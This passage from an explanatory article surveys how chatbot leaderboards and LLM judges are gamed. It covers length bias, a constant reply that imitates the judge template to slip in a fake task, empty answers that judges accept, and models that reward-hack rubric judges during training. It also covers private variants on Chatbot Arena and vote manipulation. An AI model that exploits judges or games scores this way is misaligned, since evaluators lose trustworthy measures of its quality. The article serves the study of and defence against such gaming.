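The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The three terms stand for:

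- **The chatbot.** θ is how good the chatbot is relative to the opponent, in the judge's view.
- **Length.** d is the chatbot's reply length minus the opponent's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this chatbot.
- **The prompt.** γ is how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and ψ is how much that matters for this chatbot.

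After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability for every prompt, and averages the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose two entrants face the same opponent, φ is 1 for both, and the prompt term is zero. The first entrant's replies are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The second entrant is better, but its replies are half a standard deviation shorter than the opponent's.

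| Entrant | θ | Length term | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | −0.4 | +0.76 | logistic(0.36) = 59% | logistic(−0.4) = 40% |
| Brief | 0.2 | −0.46 | logistic(−0.26) = 43% | logistic(0.2) = 55% |

The wordy entrant wins before the correction and loses after it.

The correction worked well on real chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions, instead of from 22.9% to 64.3%. Across several models, the relative spread between concise, normal and detailed versions fell from 25% to 10%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short replies, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models with long replies fell eight places. Their drop would make sense if their developers had exploited the length bias, deliberately or not.

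With length control, the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between replies, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. The increase is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so there is stronger evidence that length control makes the test harder to game than that it makes the ranking more accurate.

Controlling for length didn't completely remove its effect. Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by telling it how long its replies should be.

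Correcting for length also makes a new trick possible. An entrant can cut all but its chatbot's best replies to a few characters. Almost all of the chatbot's losses then come from short replies, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a good result at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's replies, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the chatbot's quality first, and the length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. Even 25.9% is below what every listed version of GPT-4 got with its replies intact, so this form of the trick wouldn't have raised GPT-4's score.

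Length control also assumes that extra length has no value of its own. If a user asks for a detailed plan and one chatbot covers twice as much, the correction may remove some of the advantage that chatbot deserved.

### One constant reply for every prompt

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how well an entrant could score without answering the prompts. Their "null model" was a few lines of code that returned the same text for every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in all three tests. The last column gives the best verified results for real chatbots before October 2024.

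| Test | Measure | Hand-written constant reply | Constant reply after automatic search | Best real chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Grade from 1 to 10 (first part only) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This failure is much more serious than the one in ConvAI2, where a constant reply only just beat the best chatbot on a far cruder score.

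The constant reply worked because the judge receives the instructions, the prompt and the replies as one long text. Only the layout of the template marks where a reply begins and ends. This reply imitated that layout, so the judge treated a made-up task inside the reply as the real one. An automatic search then tried small random changes to an added string of characters and kept those that made the judge more likely to choose the reply.

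Hiding the test set wouldn't have helped, because the researchers ran the search on public prompts from a different collection, without using the test's own. Length control made matters worse, raising the constant reply's win rate on AlpacaEval by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because the reply was short.

The researchers tried two defences. One was to keep the template secret and publish only reworded versions, but with a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, a reply found using reworded templates still scored 92.1% on the original. The other was a filter that rejects text with unusually high perplexity. The hand-written reply passed because no part of it was less probable than the least probable passages in GPT-4 Turbo's normal replies.

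The experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't reliably distinguish the material it was judging from the instructions it was following. The 0.98 correlation with human rankings didn't reveal this weakness because it was calculated from 38 chatbots that had all tried to answer the prompts.

This result doesn't show that ordinary entrants' scores are nearly as wrong, because a chatbot doesn't write such a reply by accident. The researchers had to construct it. They first tried simpler texts containing self-praise or assurances that every criterion was met, and GPT-4 Turbo gave those win rates below 1%. A person reading a single reply would have noticed at once that something was wrong. However, the researchers could also attach the text to a real chatbot's normal answers, so checking that the replies address the prompts isn't enough.

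Stronger judges weren't necessarily harder to fool. The hand-written reply got 2.9% from Llama-3-8B and 0.4% from the larger Llama-3-70B. The researchers suggest that these models were worse at following instructions, including the false ones in the reply. But the automatic search found versions of the reply that got about 95% from both.

### Empty answers and newer judges

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler failure they came across while training a model to solve reasoning problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with the correct answer and had to decide whether the model's answer matched. During one run, the model's answers shrank to under 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and only wrote openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept accepting as correct.

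The researchers then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges. Some were openings like this one, and others were just a space, a full stop or a colon. The table shows how often judges accepted them on questions about facts and common sense.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
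| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges were given the correct answer, which should make the task easier than judging small talk. The rates depended on the questions, and on one of the other test sets GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases. Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor majority voting reliably helped.

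Retraining did help. The researchers took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two judges on the result. Both judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, even though the new training examples didn't include those exact phrases. The smaller judge still agreed with people about as well as any judge in the study. This result is more encouraging than the attempts to patch trained scorers, perhaps because empty answers are so similar.

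OpenAI o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did far better than the older general-purpose judges without such retraining, so newer judges seem to resist the crudest tricks. They might still be fooled by a reply optimised against them specifically, as with the null model. Subtler tricks also still worked in 2025. When *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive wording to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, all 14 judges tested were susceptible and often inflated the scores. AI companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026.

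### Scoring against a written checklist

Instead of asking which reply is better, an organiser can write a checklist, often called a rubric, for each context and have the judge answer yes or no to every item. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses this method. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and the usual judge is GPT-4.1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and for one conversation

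score = points for all criteria that the reply meets / sum of all positive points

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The checklist gives 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe medicine. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance and recommends the unsafe medicine scores (8 − 6) / 12, or about 0.17, where 12 is the maximum number of points. Because the points are added together, good advice can make up for bad advice. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test, instead requires a reply to meet a set share of its 30 criteria.

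A checklist makes the verdict easier to inspect, but the result still depends heavily on the judge. When OpenAI graded its model gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.1, the model scored 53.0 on HealthBench and 22.8 on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the same model scored 6.9 and 11.6 points higher, respectively, with Gemma-4-31B as judge. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it scored 16.3 and 27.4 points higher, more than doubling its score on HealthBench Hard. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a ready-made version from a UK government collection of tests, uses GPT-4o-mini unless the user picks another judge. Two developers' HealthBench scores may therefore come from different scoring functions.

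Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when developers train on such scores. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the replies against the same checklists. At regular intervals the researchers looked at the criteria the model had only just begun to meet, according to the training judge, and calculated

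exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was false. The judge's errors were fairly ordinary. It gave full credit for meeting only one of two requirements, credited replies with claims they didn't make, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors, but about a seventh as many.

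The checklists themselves were also flawed, and a stronger judge didn't fix that. The researchers had the three checkers compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the original model. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
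| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the checklists' weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on a reply being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or irrelevant. An entrant trained on such a checklist learns to mention everything. The doctors' criteria in HealthBench also mostly reward replies for containing something, though the split is less uneven, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

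This is among the clearest evidence of gaming with recent judges, but language models, not people, determined that quality had fallen, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. They also didn't test whether rebalancing the checklists would prevent the decline. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the total checklist score rose while scores for some individual aspects of quality fell.

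Their remedy is to compare replies on each aspect separately, so that an aspect with many criteria doesn't outweigh the rest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the checklist at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to specialise in particular items. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty checklists before training begins. The first two methods help only developers, who control the training. An organiser could instead keep some criteria secret or test checklists in advance on replies that mention every item but get the content wrong.

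### Adjusting health and writing scores for length

Since long replies have more chances to meet criteria, OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that developers can use long answers to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. The company ran several of its own models at different levels of wordiness and measured how much the score rose with length. From this it derived a fixed charge:

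adjusted score = s − k × (L − 2,000) / 500

Here s is the score out of 100 and L is the length of the reply in characters. The value of k is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a version with questions from clinicians. The score of a 2,000-character reply doesn't change, while longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain some.

Adjusting for length can change which model ranks first. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest unadjusted score of OpenAI's four listed models, 51.5, and GPT-5.5 Instant had 50.9. After adjustment, GPT-5.5 Instant led 51.4 to 50.6 because its replies were shorter.

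Other developers have begun to use the formula, with larger effects. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its medical model an adjusted score of 25.25 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 41.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Based on these lengths, the unadjusted scores would be roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol, putting the smaller model ahead. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health tests, also reports the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

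The adjusted ranking may not be right. OpenAI measured the length penalty on its own models, and another company's model may fill its extra 2,000 characters with more or less useful material. AlpacaEval's regression avoids this problem by estimating the effect of length separately for each chatbot, but this makes the correction harder for entrants to predict.

A fixed penalty for length also rewards empty replies. Under the formula, a model that gave an empty reply to every HealthBench Hard question would gain 2,000 / 500 × 3.92, or 15.7 points. If its replies met none of the criteria, positive or negative, that would be its final score, not far below the 20.2 that GPT-5.3 Instant got by answering the questions. An organiser can prevent this by giving no bonus for replies under 2,000 characters, or by giving one only to replies that reach a minimum score without it.

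For creative writing, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) corrected for length in the test data of *LitBench* rather than in the scores. They collected pairs of stories that people had written for the same prompt on Reddit and counted the one with clearly more upvotes as better. A judge that always picked the longer story would have been right on 65.25% of these pairs. The researchers therefore removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 2,480.

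On these, the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, and some small open models reached only 56% to 60%, not much better than guessing. Scorers the researchers trained on other Reddit stories reached 78%. A scorer trained without first balancing the lengths reached only 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

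## From reply scores to a ranking of developers

Even an organiser who trusts the scoring function has to turn thousands of scores into a single ranking of chatbots. Luck affects that ranking, so an entrant with many tries can place higher by chance, without building a better chatbot or finding an error in the function.

### Averages, errors and ties

An average over N contexts would have come out differently with other contexts. The typical size of that variation is the standard error:

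standard error = σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the chatbot's scores across contexts. If σ is 0.3 in the invented contest, the standard error is 0.013 with 500 contexts and 0.042 with 50.

Since all entrants face the same contexts, the organiser can compare them context by context. Difficult contexts lower everyone's scores, so some of the luck cancels. If two entrants' scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

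σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / N)

If ρ is 0.5, B's lead of 0.06 over A is more than four standard errors with 500 contexts and is very unlikely to be luck. With 50 contexts, the same lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and the true order could easily be the reverse.

The organiser could call any gap below two standard errors a tie. But then A may tie with B, and B with C, although A clearly beats C. A winner-takes-all prize also needs a single winner. Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, publishes a margin of error for every model, but *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site still gave every model a separate rank when the paper was written.

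### Combining several scoring functions

The translation contest averaged the scores from several functions. An organiser can instead add up each developer's ranks, which avoids the need for a common scale. ConvAI2 used a cruder rule and sorted teams by their best rank on any one measure.

Suppose an organiser adds up ranks from five functions, giving each chatbot one point for every rival that a function places below it. Three functions place A above B and two place B above A, so A leads. If a third chatbot, C, enters, B can overtake A even though every function still orders A and B as before.

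| | Order from three functions | Order from two functions | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 3 | 2 | – |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Adding C makes B the winner, even though every function ranks C below B and none has changed its order of A and B. If B's developer also built C, entering C helped that developer win. Voting theorists call this point system the Borda count and have long known that extra candidates can change the winner.

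### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates are easy to compare when every chatbot faces the same opponent, as on AlpacaEval. When opponents differ, a chatbot that has mostly met weak ones looks better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each chatbot i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Reward models use the same formula, with one number for each reply instead of each chatbot. A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

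Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 75 of 100. The best-fitting strengths differ by ln(60/40) = 0.41 between A and B, and by ln(75/25) = 1.10 between B and C. A's strength therefore exceeds C's by 1.50, and the model predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

The prediction is reliable only if the results are a fair sample of how the chatbots perform and some chain of comparisons links every pair. Because the model gives each chatbot a single number, it also can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

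Arena converts the strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-place model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

### A tournament between chatbots

Chatbots can also compete directly, as in *ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), where seven small-talk chatbots talked to each other in pairs. Each pair played two games of 100 exchanges, with a different chatbot starting each time, for a total of 42 games. In each game, a program compared the two chatbots on seven measures and gave one point per measure to whichever did better.

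| Quality | What the program measured |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity of the sentences |
| Specificity | Variety of words and word pairs |
| Knowledge | Number of named things mentioned |
| Proactivity | Number of questions asked |
| Diversity | A penalty for repetition |
| Consistency | A penalty for answering a repeated question differently |
| Relevance | A bonus for returning to an important word from much earlier |

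The researchers turned the game results into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system that treats each player's ability as a normal distribution and updates it after every game. The whole tournament took about three minutes. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the ranking from human judges, so it put two of the 21 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. Football-style points for wins and ties gave a tau of 0.62, with four pairs in the wrong order.

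The agreement depended heavily on having each chatbot talk to a rival. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers applied the same measures to conversations that each chatbot held with itself, partly because a chatbot talking to itself rarely contradicts itself. Conversations with people gave 0.29. Removing the diversity measure from the tournament also cut the agreement to 0.24, while removing any other measure left it at 0.62 or 0.71. Most of these chatbots apparently differed in how much they repeated themselves, so newer chatbots that rarely repeat themselves might be much harder to rank.

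The tournament was also less reliable for chatbots of similar quality. When the researchers repeated it with all 35 possible groups of four, agreement averaged 0.73, but in one group it was zero, no better than guessing.

Even the 0.81 is probably too high. The researchers tried three kinds of opening line, seven conversation lengths and three ways of calculating the ranking, all on the same seven chatbots, and kept the settings that gave the closest agreement with the judges, so part of that agreement may be due to chance.

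Entrants could exploit these measures like any other feature counts, but in a tournament they could also lower an opponent's score. A chatbot that asks the same question twice loses marks for repetition but gains marks for proactivity, and if its opponent answers differently the second time, the opponent loses marks for inconsistency.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer who tests several variants of a chatbot and enters the one with the highest score benefits from luck even if all the variants are equally good. If the scores vary normally around the same true value, the expected best score lies this many standard errors above it:

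| Number of variants | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The first few variants help most, and the gain then grows very slowly. The gain is larger when the test is smaller. In the invented contest, the best of ten variants gains about 0.02 with 500 contexts and a standard error of 0.013. With 50 contexts, it gains about 0.065, enough to lift A's average of 0.30 past B's 0.36.

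Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation τ, and luck adds an error with standard deviation e, the expected share of the lead that is real is

τ² / (τ² + e²)

If τ and e are equal, half of the lead disappears when the organiser scores the winner again on new contexts. Rescoring is also the simplest remedy, as long as the developer can't choose again afterwards.

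Developers normally finish a project with several candidates and have to pick one, so choosing by score doesn't require bad intentions. The practice becomes unfair when some entrants get many more tries than others, or when the organiser publishes the score that decided the choice as if it came from a single test.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about such choices concerns Chatbot Arena, whose ranking is based on users' votes between unnamed models rather than on a fixed scoring function. LMArena, which runs it, let developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results before deciding what to publish.

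In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of data on two million comparisons. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 when the separate leaderboard for images was included. They found none from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test variants privately. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

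To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated choosing among many variants, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary of their results, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

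LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that any developer could test private variants and that this policy had been public since March 2024. In its own simulation, the best of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and even that advantage would fade as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena added that the researchers' simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants. It also argued that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

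A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. After 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of a score is about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. But when models are three points apart, even 11 points can move a model up three or four places, at least until the new votes arrive. A developer with many variants exploits chance differences in scores, so it is also no defence that the copies' scores differed only by chance.

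LMArena's argument about finding the best variant is sound if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best to use. Singh and colleagues doubted this, because developers who test many variants also collect many of the users' prompts. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The use of an LLM judge makes the result more relevant to an organiser with a fixed scoring function.

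Singh and colleagues called for a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit of perhaps three private variants at a time, and equal treatment of all developers in how often models appear and when they are retired. LMArena adopted a milder remedy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several private variants and keep the results to themselves, but if they release one of these variants, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

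### Entering copies openly

A developer can get extra chances without any private testing by entering the same model several times under different names. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket. If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies, that developer comes first with probability

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, entering five copies of a model raises its developer's chance of winning from 10% to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places after their developer added one copy. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

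Banning copies is difficult, because a developer can alter a model slightly and call it new. Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require the organiser to know which entries are copies. Developers must rank their own entries in advance, and no entry may score higher than one its developer placed above it. If a developer ranks X above Y, and X scores 1,200 and Y scores 1,215, the organiser lowers Y to 1,200. The developer's best result is still X's score, so adding Y doesn't give the developer another chance at a lucky high score.

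The method penalizes developers for honest mistakes. A developer who wrongly ranks a weak model above a strong one lowers the strong one's standing, no matter how many votes are collected. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring a developer's ranking of two models when the votes already separate them clearly.

With a fixed scoring function, a copy that always gives the same replies to the same contexts gets the same score as the original, so it can't score higher by luck, but it can still collect prize money. In the invented contest, splitting $1,000 in proportion to the scores gave B $450. If B enters its chatbot twice, the two entries together receive 0.72 / 1.16 of the money, or $621, and A's share falls from $375 to $259.

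### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, reported an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable model was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

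In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. LMArena's correction for length and formatting moved it only from second to fifth place, so most of the gap to the released model must have had other causes. The gap in rank also exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models in between had nearly the same score.

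Meta had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. A Meta executive denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

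The votes may have been honest, and the ranking recorded that people preferred the experimental version's replies. But it didn't show how they would rate the model that Meta released. A fixed scoring function would have had the same problem, because it scores whatever replies the developer supplies.

If a model appears on Arena's leaderboard before its public release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

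### Learning from repeated scores

A developer who can submit a chatbot repeatedly can fit it to a hidden test set without seeing the set. The developer could make a small random change before each submission, keep it if the score rises and discard it if the score falls. Some of the changes kept would improve the chatbot in general, but others would only happen to suit the contexts in the test, and these would add up over hundreds of rounds.

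Such fitting can be much more powerful than choosing one variant from many, because it combines the luck of many submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) notes that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and proposes a leaderboard that reveals less. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

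With a margin of 0.01, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score on the test set | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.297 | 0.318 | 0.322 |
| Score shown to the entrant | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The entrant can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the third, so there is no small gain to build on. For scores between 0 and 1, Blum and Hardt prove that the error stays below a constant times

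(log k / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of test items. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by ten, but it multiplies this bound by only 1.26. A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed margin and publishes only statistically significant improvements.

The protection has limits. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many test items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder also depends on identifying who is submitting, because the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

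Most organisers rely on simpler measures. ConvAI2 allowed one submission a month. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, limits how often people may submit and splits its test data in two. Participants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. The split keeps most errors in the public scores from affecting the final ranking, though it doesn't make those scores accurate.

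### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Kaggle's two sets of scores also show how much participants fit their programs to the public part. In a contest on Higgs boson data with almost 2,000 participants, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the public leader dropped to eighth in the final ranking. That team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The winner's lead held up in later statistical checks.

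Large drops like this seem to be exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings across 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle contest, they also found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) does show contests with wide gaps between public and private scores, but it chose those contests because of their gaps.

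A small drop for the leader is normal even without repeated fitting. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for search programs, found that the top entry would on average have ranked third or fourth on a private set of queries. The private set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public one, so much of that drop could be noise.

Scores on small, heavily used tests are less trustworthy. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 independent entries each had an even chance of solving every task, the luckiest would solve about 69. Real entries are neither independent nor equally good, so luck probably raised the actual top score by much less, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

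The reassuring results from Kaggle are only about overfitting. Both parts of Kaggle's test data use the same scoring rule, so a trick that exploits the rule works equally well on both. The ConvAI2 organisers' constant reply had the highest F1 on both the practice and the hidden conversations, so a comparison of public and private scores would have shown almost no overfitting.

Neither a monthly limit nor the Ladder helps against such tricks if the scoring function is public, because entrants can find the tricks without submitting anything.

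### Adding votes, prompts and models

Rankings based on comparisons have further weaknesses because of how the Bradley–Terry model combines results. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that it behaves like the Borda count, so a chatbot's position depends on results between other chatbots and on which chatbots take part. They simulated three kinds of manipulation using more than 100,000 stored human votes on 55 chatbots from LMArena. For ethical reasons, they tried none of them on the live leaderboard.

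| Manipulation | How it helps the favoured model | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | People vote for it or against its rivals, whatever they think of the replies | 15–20 places |
| Strategic prompts | People choose prompts of a kind it answers well and then vote honestly | 15 places |
| Added models | Extra entries take more wins from its rivals than from it | 15 places |
| Added models and strategic prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

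These are the largest effects, and most models moved much less. Adding models typically produced a rise of one to seven places, and even the combination moved only nine models by more than ten. The larger effects also required many votes, up to a tenth of the whole collection, although moving a model two or three places often required less than 2%. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

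The number of votes or entries a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main leaderboard has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as the collection, so large changes there would take much more effort. Its specialised leaderboards for tasks such as coding are closer in size to the collection.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest a different defence for each manipulation. An organiser can counter strategic votes by verifying accounts and looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. Sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving each group a fixed weight can counter strategic prompts. But a manipulator can choose prompts by a less obvious trait than language. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places.

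One defence against added models comes from elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count, and researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic candidates there. Nauru uses a variant that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the same tactics appear to work less well there. A similar weighting in the Bradley–Terry model cut the largest rise in rank from added models from 15 places to eight. The average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change only prevents the extreme cases.

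In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) asked how few results would have to change for another model to come first. They used a mathematical approximation to find the most influential results.

| Collection | Number of results | Reversals needed | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
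| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |

A lead that depends on three votes out of 57,477 is effectively a tie. The result therefore suggests false precision in the ranking more than fragile data. Random changes barely affected the overall order. When the researchers required the new order to hold beyond the margins of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average, which is a good argument for publishing ties. MT-Bench was much more robust despite having far fewer results.

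Replacing human voters with a program removes the people who could vote strategically, but it doesn't make a close ranking more certain, since the collection with LLM judges was nearly as fragile as the one with human votes. An organiser who chooses the contexts also prevents strategic prompts, but in a tournament like ChatMatch every chatbot still influences the contexts its opponent has to answer.

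Added models remain a problem wherever chatbots are ranked by their results against each other. An organiser can avoid this by comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does, so that a new entry doesn't change the other chatbots' win rates. The opponent needs replacing from time to time, because once the best chatbots all have win rates close to 100%, those rates hardly distinguish them.

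## Recognisable tests and chatbots the organiser cannot inspect

A ranking is only useful if each entrant's own chatbot wrote the replies and would answer ordinary users in the same way. An organiser who has a copy of the chatbot can check both. But many chatbots run on their developers' machines, where a developer can answer each message with the chatbot, another company's model or a prepared reply.

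Prepared answers can be a problem even when the organiser runs the program, because developers only need to guess the questions. The questions in the Loebner Prize were fairly easy to guess.

### The Loebner Prize selection round

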